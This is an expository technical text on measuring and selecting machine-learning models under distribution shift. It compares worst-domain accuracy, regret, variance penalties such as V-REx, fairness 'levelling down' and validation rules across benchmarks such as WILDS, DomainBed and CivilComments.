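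## Hard domains, and equal accuracy that is merely low

Any model will have low accuracy on a reviewer whose star ratings have little to do with their text. This affects every summary of the lower tail, because the domain with the lowest accuracy may simply be the hardest. Measures of spread have a different flaw, because a model that is equally bad in every domain has no spread.

### The lowest accuracy and the largest loss

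For this reason, Koh and colleagues rejected worst-session accuracy for the wheat benchmark. The table compares their Europe-trained model with the in-domain reference, a second model trained partly on images from the test sessions. The difference between the two models' accuracies on a session measures how much accuracy the first model loses because it was not trained on images from that session.

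| Session | Session unseen (%) | Reference: session seen (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraref_2 | 16.0 | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| Terraref_1 | 17.9 | 48.9 | 31.0 |
| UQ_1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 12.8 |
| UQ_10 | 39.6 | 61.7 | 22.1 |
| KSU_3 | 48.9 | 73.3 | 24.4 |
| Usask_1 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 1.2 |
| Macro average, all 21 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 13.7 |

Terraref_2 has the lowest accuracy, but six other sessions lose more points, and Terraref_1 loses the most. KSU_3, the median session by accuracy, has the second-largest loss. UQ_1, which sets the tenth percentile, loses less than the average session. A developer who looked only at the lower tail would miss the problem in Kansas, where all four sessions lose about 20 points or more.

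Koh and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Arizona photographs to strong contrast and to wheat heads hidden under leaves. Across all 21 sessions, the correlation between the reference and the first model's accuracy is 0.88, so differences in difficulty account for about three quarters of the variance in accuracy between sessions.

Which domain loses the most depends on the measure. Terraref_1 loses the most points, but KSU_3 has the largest relative increase in error rate, from 26.7% to 51.1%. The difference between two accuracies also combines the noise in both. On UQ_2, both models' accuracies had standard deviations of more than 12 points across training runs, so the loss of 5.1 points is uninformative.

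On the FMoW satellite images, most of the failure came from the shift. The reference model, whose training set includes data similar to the worst region, reaches 48.6% accuracy there, compared with 32.3% for the original model. It narrows the region's gap below pooled accuracy from 20.7 points to 8.8. On the wheat data, including similar data in training narrows Terraref_2's gap below the macro average only from 33.6 points to 28.6.

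### Groups with noisier labels

Koh and colleagues could not calculate such references for the groups in CivilComments. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train an accurate model on them alone. Koh and colleagues warn that some groups may be harder because their labels are noisier, since annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities.

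Even a little label noise can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy when the groups are split by label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments about some identity are truly toxic, and annotators mislabel 3% of toxic and harmless comments alike. They will then label 97 toxic comments and 27 harmless ones as toxic. A perfect filter would classify those 27 as harmless, but they would count as errors, so its measured accuracy on the "toxic" group would be 97/124, or 78%. The same filter would score 92% on the "toxic" group for another identity if the only difference were that annotators mislabelled 1% of the comments.

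At least ten people labelled each comment in CivilComments, so how often they disagreed about each identity could give a rough estimate of label noise without any new annotation.

### Subtracting a baseline during training

Differences in difficulty also distort training for the worst case. Group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, even if no model could reduce that loss much further.

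Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, dealt with this problem in language models, which assign probabilities to text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. News is less predictable than restaurant reviews, so even an ideal model has a higher loss on news. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of the best possible model for each topic $z$:

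$$
\ell(x,z;\theta) = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(x)}_{\text{model's loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(-\log p(x\mid z)\big)}_{\text{lowest attainable loss}} .
$$

Their method, topic CVaR, minimises the superquantile of this baselined loss, which is its mean over the topics where it is highest.

Nobody knows the best possible model for a topic, so Oren and colleagues estimate that model's average loss with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. A bigram model is far from ideal, but this doesn't matter if it falls short by the same amount on every topic, because adding a constant to every topic's loss does not change which topic has the highest loss.

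Topic CVaR was tested on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When only 10% of the training sentences were reviews and the rest were news, standard training gave a perplexity of 43, and topic CVaR reduced it by 5.5. Without the baseline, topic CVaR concentrated training almost entirely on news, and the model did worse on reviews.

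This is good evidence that a baseline can protect an easy minority topic from a hard majority one. But the main tests used only reviews, so they favoured any method that shifts weight away from news. Standard training did better on common news sentences.

### Worst accuracy and worst regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the general version of this idea. A model's regret on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss $R_P(f)$ minus the lowest expected loss of any model in the class $\mathcal{F}$ under consideration. They propose to minimise the worst regret:

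$$
\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; \max_{P}\; \Big[ R_P(f) - \min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}} R_P(f') \Big].
$$

The worst loss and the worst regret rank models identically if the lowest attainable loss is the same in every domain, but they can favour different models if it varies. For example, the best attainable accuracy might be 95% at hospital A but only 70% at hospital B, where the scans are blurred.

| Model | Hospital A (%) | Hospital B (%) | Worst accuracy (%) | Worst regret (points) |
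|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 66 | 66 | 4 |
| 2 | 80 | 68 | 68 | 15 |

Model 2 has the higher worst accuracy, being two points better than model 1 at hospital B but 14 points worse at hospital A. Model 1 has the lower worst regret because its accuracy is close to the best attainable at both hospitals.

Agarwal and Zhang prove their point with an even simpler problem, estimating a mean under squared loss. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate must be either 0.3 or 0.6. The estimate 0.6 has the lower worst loss, 0.26 against 0.29, but 0.25 of each figure is unavoidable variance in the second distribution. The estimate 0.3 has the lower worst regret, 0.03 against 0.21.

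Regret can also make the worse choice, as another of their examples shows. The table below restates it as error rates.

| Model | Domain 1 error (%) | Domain 2 error (%) | Worst error (%) | Worst regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 | 51 | 40 | 51 | 51 |

Model 3 is the sensible choice, and it has the lowest worst error. Model 2's worst regret is one point lower than model 3's, although model 2 makes more than twice as many errors as model 3 in domain 2. Worst regret is misleading here because the standard for domain 1 is model 1, which makes no errors there but is always wrong in domain 2. No model that works in both domains comes near that standard. Regret therefore depends on which models are compared. A reference model trained on all the domains together, like the one for wheat, avoids this problem, but it may set too low a standard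 for some domains.

Agarwal and Zhang's theory covers only test distributions that reweight the training data, so it does not cover a hospital whose scans look unlike any in the training set. Their algorithm's running time also grows with the square of the number of examples. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) is later work on algorithms for the same objective ("excess risk" is another name for regret).

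The main drawback of reporting regret is the amount of data it needs. For classifiers, a reference requires labelled examples from every domain, some of which must be used for training. On the wheat data, this used up half the test set.

A model can also have low regret on a domain where its accuracy is poor. A model that matched the reference on Terraref_2 would have no regret there, but its accuracy would be only 34.7%. In medicine, the reference for some patients may be low because their records are incomplete or because a device works poorly on darker skin. Better data or equipment could raise the attainable accuracy, but a score based on regret does not show this. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy and the reference as well as the regret.

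### Equal because equally poor

Accuracy can also be equal across domains because it is low everywhere. A program that labels the comments in CivilComments by tossing a coin is right about half the time in all 16 groups, so its expected gap is zero. No trained model in the benchmark can match that. The coin's worst-group accuracy of 50% is only six points below ERM's 56.0%. Their pooled accuracies are much further apart, at 50% for the coin and 92.2% for ERM.

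Real training methods can produce a milder version of this. CORAL's gap on FMoW was smaller than ERM's, but CORAL was less accurate than ERM in all five regions.

### Training for equal losses

Some methods reduce the spread deliberately. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, introduced V-REx, one of the two methods that did best in Hwang and colleagues' tests on coloured digits. If $R_e$ is the average loss in training domain $e$ and there are $m$ domains, V-REx minimises

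$$
\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).
$$

With $\beta=0$ only the total loss matters, and as $\beta$ grows, training concentrates on making the losses equal. Differentiating with respect to $R_e$ gives the weight of each domain in a training step:

$$
1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\left(R_e - \bar R\right),
$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean loss. Domains with above-average losses get more weight. For a domain with a low enough loss, the weight is negative, so a training step pushes its loss up. With two domains whose losses are 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5 at $\beta=5$, but −1 and 3 at $\beta=20$.

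Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that raising the loss in the best domains is counter-intuitive, but argue that it can be necessary. The table shows their results on the coloured-digits test that Eastwood and colleagues also used.

| Method | Training domains (%) | Test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Trained on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

As with EQRM, equalising the losses makes the model rely less on colour. V-REx loses 16 points in the training domains and gains more than 50 in the test domain. Krueger and colleagues mark some results in this comparison as tuned on the test data. When they chose settings in the DomainBed testbed using only data from the training domains, V-REx averaged 52.1% on coloured digits and ERM averaged 52.0%.

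The penalty can make predictions worse when some domains are noisier than others, because it doesn't distinguish loss the model could reduce from loss caused by noise in the data. Krueger and colleagues warn that it can force "equally bad predictions everywhere".

They work through a small example. A quantity $Y$ has a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, with $Y = wX_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 = vY + N_2$, where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent noise. A model predicts $Y$ as $aX_1 + bX_2$. If $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$, its mean squared error is

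$$
\big(a + w(bv-1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2 \;+\; (bv-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 \;+\; b^2\sigma_2^2 .
$$

If only $\sigma_2^2$ varies between domains, the error is the same in all of them only when $b=0$. The best choice of $a$ is then $w$, so the model relies on the cause, as intended. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ varies, equal errors require $b=1/v$. The best choice of $a$ is then zero, so the model relies entirely on the effect. The penalty thus leads to opposite models, depending on which noise differs between domains.

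Experiments confirmed the problem. In one task where the noise in $Y$ varied, V-REx's mean squared error in estimating the weights of the effects was 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline, the variance of $Y$ in each domain, which reduced the error to 1.04 on that task but made V-REx worse on tasks where it had worked well. One likely reason is that a baseline helps only if it tracks the attainable loss, and the variance of $Y$ overstates that loss because it includes the part that $X_1$ can predict.

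The timing of the penalty also matters. On the coloured digits, a strong penalty early in training pushed the network towards giving the same prediction for every image, before it had learned any useful features. Such a network has nearly equal losses in every domain, for the same reason as the coin. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theory behind V-REx inadequate and proposed a slightly different penalty with a rule for setting its strength.

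### Levelling down

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning call this problem levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term to mean closing a gap by making a better-served group worse off without benefiting the others.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of their cancers. Its developers can flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If that does not close the gap, they can also stop flagging some uncertain cases among white patients. The figures below are invented to illustrate the two steps.

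| System | Recall, Black patients (%) | Recall, white patients (%) | Mean (%) | Worst (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Flag more Black patients | 80 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 10 |
| Also flag fewer white patients | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The last step helps nobody and misses more cancers, yet it produces the smallest gap. Only the mean gets worse. The worst-group figure does not change, and a score that adds the gap to the worst error, such as worst-plus-gap, would improve.

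Maximising accuracy while requiring equality often results in levelling down. A classifier would get many of its least certain cases wrong anyway, so changing its decisions on them loses the least accuracy. Closing a gap with the smallest loss of accuracy therefore usually means changing uncertain cases in both groups, which raises recall in one and lowers it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the gap while lowering average recall in every group.

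Philosophers have long raised the same objection to valuing equality alone. Abolishing public housing would make its distribution perfectly equal, which on that view would be an improvement in at least one respect, however badly it affected the tenants. The usual reply is that most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and some value equality for its effects, such as less stigma or conflict. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such effects could sometimes justify levelling down, but argue that fairness researchers rarely measure them. In cancer screening, levelling down clearly harms the patients whose tumours are missed as a result.

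The objection has less force against V-REx because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, equal losses are the goal in fairness research, whereas V-REx uses them as a means of doing well in new domains. The accuracy it gives up on the coloured digits came from using colour as a shortcut, which fails in the test domain. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model. Colour still predicts the label at the sites that supplied the training data, so users there would lose 16 points of accuracy without any benefit.

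### Reporting the spread with a level

Mittelstadt and colleagues consider gap measures useful as a warning that a system treats groups differently. They object to using them to decide which model to deploy, and to reporting only the gap, because a reader then cannot tell which group gained or lost. The simplest remedy is to publish every group's accuracy. If there are too many groups, researchers should report the spread with an average.

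A mean and a standard deviation together limit how bad the worst domain can be. For any $D$ accuracies,

$$
\text{worst} \;\ge\; \text{macro} - \sqrt{D-1}\;\times\;\text{standard deviation}.
$$

For ERM on FMoW, the macro average over the five regions is 51.6% and the standard deviation is 9.8 points. Together these imply a lower bound of about 32% for every region, whereas the standard deviation alone sets no lower limit. The worst region's accuracy is 32.3%, close to the bound because that region is far below four similar ones. With many domains the bound is usually too loose to be useful, and for the 21 wheat sessions it is below zero.

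Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative to closing gaps. Developers choose a minimum acceptable level, such as 80% recall for every group, and then maximise accuracy subject to it. Lowering recall for a group already above the minimum does not help satisfy the constraint, so developers have no reason to level down. Choosing the minimum requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A minimum for recall also needs a limit on false alarms, because a system that flags everyone has perfect recall.

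In-domain references help show whether a minimum is realistic. If wheat breeders required 50% accuracy in every session, even the reference model would fail on both Arizona sessions and on UQ_1. For those sessions, the breeders would need better photographs, more training data or a different model, or would have to count the wheat heads by hand.

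## What each metric rewards when it is used to choose a model

Developers also use these summaries to decide which of many trained models to keep. A developer typically trains a network dozens of times with different learning rates, penalty strengths and random starting points, and saves a copy at intervals during each run. Every copy is a candidate. The developer measures each candidate's accuracy on validation data, which the network did not train on, combines the per-domain accuracies into one score $S$, and keeps the candidate with the highest:

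$$
\hat m = \arg\max_m\; S\big(a_1(m),\dots,a_D(m)\big).
$$

One candidate model is usually better than another in some domains and worse in others, so the choice between them depends on how much the score changes when accuracy in one domain rises by a point.

| Score | Effect of one more point in domain $d$ | Candidates it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Rises by $w_d$ | Those that fit the large domains |
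| Macro average | Rises by $1/D$ | Those that gain where gains are easy, however small the domain |
| Worst domain | Rises by 1 if $d$ alone is lowest, until it catches up with the next; otherwise no change | Those that gain in one domain, even at the others' expense |
| Tenth percentile | Rises by up to 1 if $d$ is at the cut; usually no change otherwise | Those that gain near the cut |
| Variance (lower is better) | Changes by about $2(a_d-\text{macro})/D$ | Those with uniform accuracy |

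On the wheat data, a developer who selects by pooled accuracy would give up ten points on the seven images of UQ_3 for any gain above 0.7 points on the 100 images of Usask_1. One who selects by the macro average would give up nine points on Usask_1 to gain ten on UQ_3. Under worst-domain accuracy, a candidate that gains one point in the weakest domain beats one that gains ten points in every other domain. Selecting for low variance penalises gains in above-average domains, so it can favour a model that is worse in its strong domains and no better in its weak ones.

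Selection also favours lucky candidates. Suppose that 50 candidates each have a true accuracy of 80% in a domain with 100 validation examples, and that their errors are independent. The best measured accuracy will be about 89%, nine points above the true value. With 5,000 examples, the excess would be just over one point. Real candidates share many errors, which makes the excess smaller, but a worst-domain score from a small domain is still much noisier than a pooled score.

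### Three selection rules

A developer preparing for new domains usually has no validation data from them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat model selection as a learning problem that needs its own assumptions. They argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compare three such rules.

| Rule | How it scores a candidate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
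| Training-domain validation | Accuracy on examples held back from all the training domains, pooled | New domains resemble the training domains |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Train without each training domain in turn, test on the omitted one and average the accuracies | All domains come from one population, and the goal is expected accuracy on a new one |
| Test-domain validation (the "oracle") | Accuracy on examples held back from the test domain | Labelled data from the new domain are available |

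Training-domain validation selects by pooled accuracy, and leave-one-domain-out selects by a macro average. The oracle selects by accuracy on the test domain. None of these rules considers the worst domain or the spread of accuracy across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the oracle to see what better selection could achieve, but do not accept it as a fair way to benchmark. They limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and do not allow early stopping.

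The first version of the DomainBed study tested nine training methods on seven image datasets, hiding one domain at a time. It used 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains. MMD, like CORAL, trains a network to produce similar features in every domain.

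| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets (%) | Best other method (%) | ERM, coloured digits (%) | IRM, coloured digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by as much as one point under any selection rule. ERM's average varied by five points depending on the rule, so the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of a specialised method over ERM. Much of that variation comes from the coloured digits. Without them, ERM would average 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle. The digits have only three domains, so when leave-one-domain-out omits one in addition to the test domain, only one is left for training, which is too few for methods that compare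 domains.

ERM also beat the best averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers, for instance by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the same changes might have improved the specialised methods in those papers.

### Does validation accuracy favour standard training?

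The results on the coloured digits suggest that training-domain validation is another reason why no method pulled ahead. With oracle selection, IRM reached 70.2%, nearly 12 points more than ERM. IRM's candidates therefore included models that relied less on colour, but training-domain validation did not select them.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that selection by validation accuracy alone will tend to choose ERM, because ERM minimises the loss on the same domains that supply the validation data. DomainBed selects among each method's candidates separately, but a similar bias can operate there. Among IRM's candidates, validation accuracy would tend to favour those with a weak penalty, which behave most like ERM.

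On the training domains, a classifier that uses only colour has higher worst-domain accuracy, as well as higher pooled accuracy, than one that uses shape, so selecting by worst-domain accuracy would still choose the colour classifier. Only a measure of how much accuracy varies across domains favours the shape classifier.

Ye and colleagues measure spread in the network's features instead of its accuracies. They choose the model $f$ with the highest value of

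$$
\text{Acc}_f - r_0 V_f, \qquad V_f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\; \max_{y,\,e\ne e'} \text{TV}\big(P_e(\phi_i\mid y),\,P_{e'}(\phi_i\mid y)\big).
$$

Here $\text{Acc}_f$ is validation accuracy and $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ are the features the network computes before its final layer. For each feature, the formula takes the largest difference between its distributions in two domains $e$ and $e'$ among examples with the same label $y$. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The weight $r_0$ is the standard deviation of accuracy divided by that of $V_f$, calculated over models within ten points of the best validation accuracy. The accuracy term is essential because a network that computes the same features for every input has no variation.

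The criterion comes from a bound on how much the worst-domain loss can rise when unseen domains are added to the known ones. Ye and colleagues assume that some function $s$ of an informative feature's variation between the known domains limits its variation over all domains. For a network with a linear final layer, they prove that the increase in loss is at most proportional to $s(V)$. Nobody can calculate $s$ from the known domains. The proof also uses a stricter $V$ that covers every linear combination of features, whereas the practical version checks features one at a time. It would miss two features that each have the same distribution at both hospitals but rise together at one and move in opposite directions at the other.

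For each hidden domain in three datasets, Ye and colleagues trained 200 models with ERM and four other methods, then compared the model that scored best on their criterion with the one that had the highest validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Average, chosen by accuracy (%) | Average, chosen by the criterion (%) | Worst domain, by accuracy (%) | Worst domain, by the criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
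| PACS | 84.9 | 86.6 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| Office-Home | 67.1 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| VLCS | 75.7 | 76.3 | 64.8 | 67.0 |

The average gains are 1.66, 1.00 and 0.63 points. The criterion chose a better model for nine of the 12 hidden domains, the same model for two and a worse model for one. Three domains account for nearly three quarters of the total gain, and the results have no error bars, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

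### A trade-off that may be flat

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, reach a similar criterion by a different argument. Let $f$ be the part of a network that turns inputs into features, with a fixed classifier on top. Let $C(f)$ be the loss on the seen domains, and $D(f)$ the discrepancy between seen and unseen domains in the joint distribution of features and labels. They define the smallest discrepancy attainable with a loss of at most $\Delta$:

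$$
T(\Delta) = \min_f D(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(f)\le\Delta .
$$

They prove that $T$ never rises as $\Delta$ grows, because a looser limit on the loss leaves more choices of $f$. They also prove that $T$ is convex if the measure of discrepancy is convex, by mixing the best choices of $f$ at two different limits.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to minimise the loss and the discrepancy together, but their theorem does not prove this. It describes the shape of any trade-off without showing that one exists. A constant $T$ also satisfies the theorem, and there is no trade-off if some $f$ has both the lowest loss and the lowest discrepancy.

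Their selection score is 0.8 times the validation loss plus 0.2 times the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the feature distributions of the training domains. For each setting, they discard the 5% of candidates with the lowest validation loss and the half with the highest. They compared this selection method with training-domain validation for 12 training methods.

| Dataset | Methods that improved | Mean accuracy, usual rule (%) | Mean accuracy, new rule (%) |
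|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Coloured digits, hardest domain | 9 of 12 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

On PACS, most methods improved, but the mean fell because three methods lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On the digits, the largest gain was 5.4 points, for V-REx. Its accuracy was still only 15.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the new rule had not selected a model that ignored colour.

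### Setting one hospital aside

A developer with data from several hospitals can keep one hospital out of training and use its data only to choose a model. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compares this with choosing a model on pooled validation data from the training hospitals.

One of their tasks was to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. They trained on patients from three US regions, tested on patients from the South, and used hospitals with no recorded region as the separate validation site. In two other tasks, they trained on chest X-rays from two US collections, selected models on a third and tested them on one from outside the US. The table gives ERM's AUC on the test site.

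| Task | Selected on pooled training sites | Selected on the separate site |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| Eight X-ray labels | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| Deaths, with a strong artificial shortcut | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| Deaths, with a weaker artificial shortcut | 0.694 | 0.697 |

On the original data, the separate site gave slightly worse results for ERM in all three tasks. Across all eight training methods, it gave worse results in 19 of 24 comparisons, though most differences were within the variation between runs.

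For the strong shortcut, Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the true outcome to each patient's record, then made it wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% at the validation site and 90% in the South. Choosing models on pooled validation data selected ones that relied on the copy, and these did worse than guessing in the South. Choosing on the separate site's data more than doubled the AUC without any change of training method, but it was still well below the 0.87 that ERM achieved without the added feature. With the weaker shortcut, which was wrong for 20% to 40% of patients in training, the choice of validation data made almost no difference.

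Zhang and colleagues designed the validation site to lie between the training and test sites, and they say its advantage under these shifts was to be expected. A developer with one spare hospital does not know whether that hospital differs from the training sites in the same way as the hospitals that will use the model.

Selecting by pooled AUC can also reward a model for recognising the hospital. In the pneumonia task, 7.4% of images in one training collection were positive, compared with 2.5% in the other. Ranking the images by collection alone would give a pooled AUC of about 0.62.

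### Group labels for training and for selection

A developer can select a model directly by worst-group accuracy if the domains are known subpopulations and each validation example is labelled with its group. Sagawa and colleagues' test results on hair colour in celebrity photographs indicate how selecting by each metric would affect performance.

| Method | Setting | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
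|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| ERM | Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| ERM | Stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Group DRO | Standard | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO | Strong penalty on large weights | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO | Stopped early | 91.8 | 88.3 |

A developer choosing by average accuracy would select ERM with a strong penalty, which classifies only 37.8% of the worst group correctly. Even among group DRO models, the developer would select the standard setting and lose almost all of the method's benefit. A developer choosing by worst-group accuracy would select group DRO stopped early, whose average accuracy is four points below the highest.

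Early stopping also helped group DRO on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 86.0%. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 77.7%.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much model selection depends on group labels. They used the same three datasets and CivilComments, and tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method. Some methods balance the classes or groups, either by giving rare ones more weight or by discarding examples until all are the same size. JTT trains one network, then trains another with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group test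 accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Uses groups in training | Selected by worst group (%) | Selected by average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighted classes | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Subsampled classes | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

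Selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points. ERM selected by worst-group accuracy does better on that measure than any method selected by average accuracy, including those that use group labels in training. In these experiments, group labels therefore help more in selection than in training. They are also cheaper to collect for selection, because validation sets are smaller. The celebrity data have 162,770 training photographs and 19,867 for validation.

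The ranking of the methods also depends on the selection score. Group DRO ranks first when the developer selects models by worst-group accuracy, but subsampling the groups does better when the developer selects by average accuracy.

A thorough hyperparameter search greatly reduces group DRO's lead over ERM. In Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison, which used worst-group accuracy to choose when to stop training, group DRO led by 41 points on the celebrity photographs and 28 on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues, who also searched over batch sizes and a range of learning rates, found leads of seven points on the photographs and less than two on Waterbirds. The two teams' code and settings differ in other ways, so the search may not explain the whole change.

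Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest discards most of the data. On Waterbirds, it leaves 224 of 4,795 training images because the smallest of the four groups has only 56. It still reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 87.1% for group DRO, a difference within the variation between runs. It also depended least on how the settings that limit overfitting were chosen. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points on average, while group DRO lost 10.3.

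The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and the best balancing method reached 69.6%. In this dataset, the shortcut is that words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. Few sentences contain such words, so Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing loses more by wasting useful data than it gains by removing the shortcut.

### Selecting by the worst class

A developer without group labels can still calculate accuracy for each class. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether that is enough for choosing a model. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. They used each selection score to choose a stopping point in a training run, then measured how far worst-group test accuracy at that point was below its highest value in the run.

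| Checkpoint chosen | Loss, mean of 12 datasets (points) | Loss on CheXpert | Loss on NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | 3.4 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 5.5 | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Highest AUC | 6.7 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 | 30.9 | 7.1 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

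Worst-class accuracy was the best or joint best of 14 scores on ten of the datasets. In their main text, Yang and colleagues report losses of 1.8 points for worst-class accuracy and 15.0 for overall accuracy, but across only six datasets.

In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, one class is much rarer than the other, so a model can reach high overall accuracy while missing most of the rare class. On NICO++, which has 60 classes, selecting for equal class accuracies did very badly, probably because the checkpoints with the most equal accuracies had low accuracy on every class.

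Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy works because the weakest group often belongs to the weakest class, such as the toxic comments in CivilComments. The method needs no group labels, but it cannot detect a hospital where a model does badly on every class if high accuracy at the other hospitals keeps the overall accuracy for each class high. The CXRMultisite dataset comes close to this case, combining X-rays from two hospitals so that most pneumonia patients come from one and most healthy patients from the other. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points there, its largest loss on any dataset.

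The small average loss also slightly overstates how well worst-class accuracy works as a selection score, because two of the 12 datasets have no recorded attributes. Their groups are the classes, so the selection score is the same measure as the target.

Good selection cannot make up for poor candidate models. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods improved on ERM when the data contained a shortcut or some classes were rare. The methods helped little when some attributes were rare, and not at all when the test data contained attributes absent from training. On Living17, which tests whether a model can recognise unfamiliar subtypes of animals, selecting by the worst class lost only 1.6 points, but every method's worst-group accuracy was between 24% and 33%.

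### Precision and calibration

A model chosen for its worst-group accuracy can score worse on other metrics. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy often rose as worst-case precision fell. Worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class, where precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct.

The comment filter from the CivilComments example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. At its original threshold, the filter catches 56 of them and wrongly flags 36 harmless comments, so its precision is 61%. After the developer lowers the threshold, it catches 75 toxic comments but wrongly flags 81 harmless ones. Accuracy in the worst group rises from 56% to 75%, but precision falls to 48%, so more than half of the comments the filter removes are harmless.

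A better model can improve both worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, whereas moving a threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. On Waterbirds, LISA had a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 69.1% for ERM, and a worst-case precision of 79.5%, compared with 60.7% for ERM.

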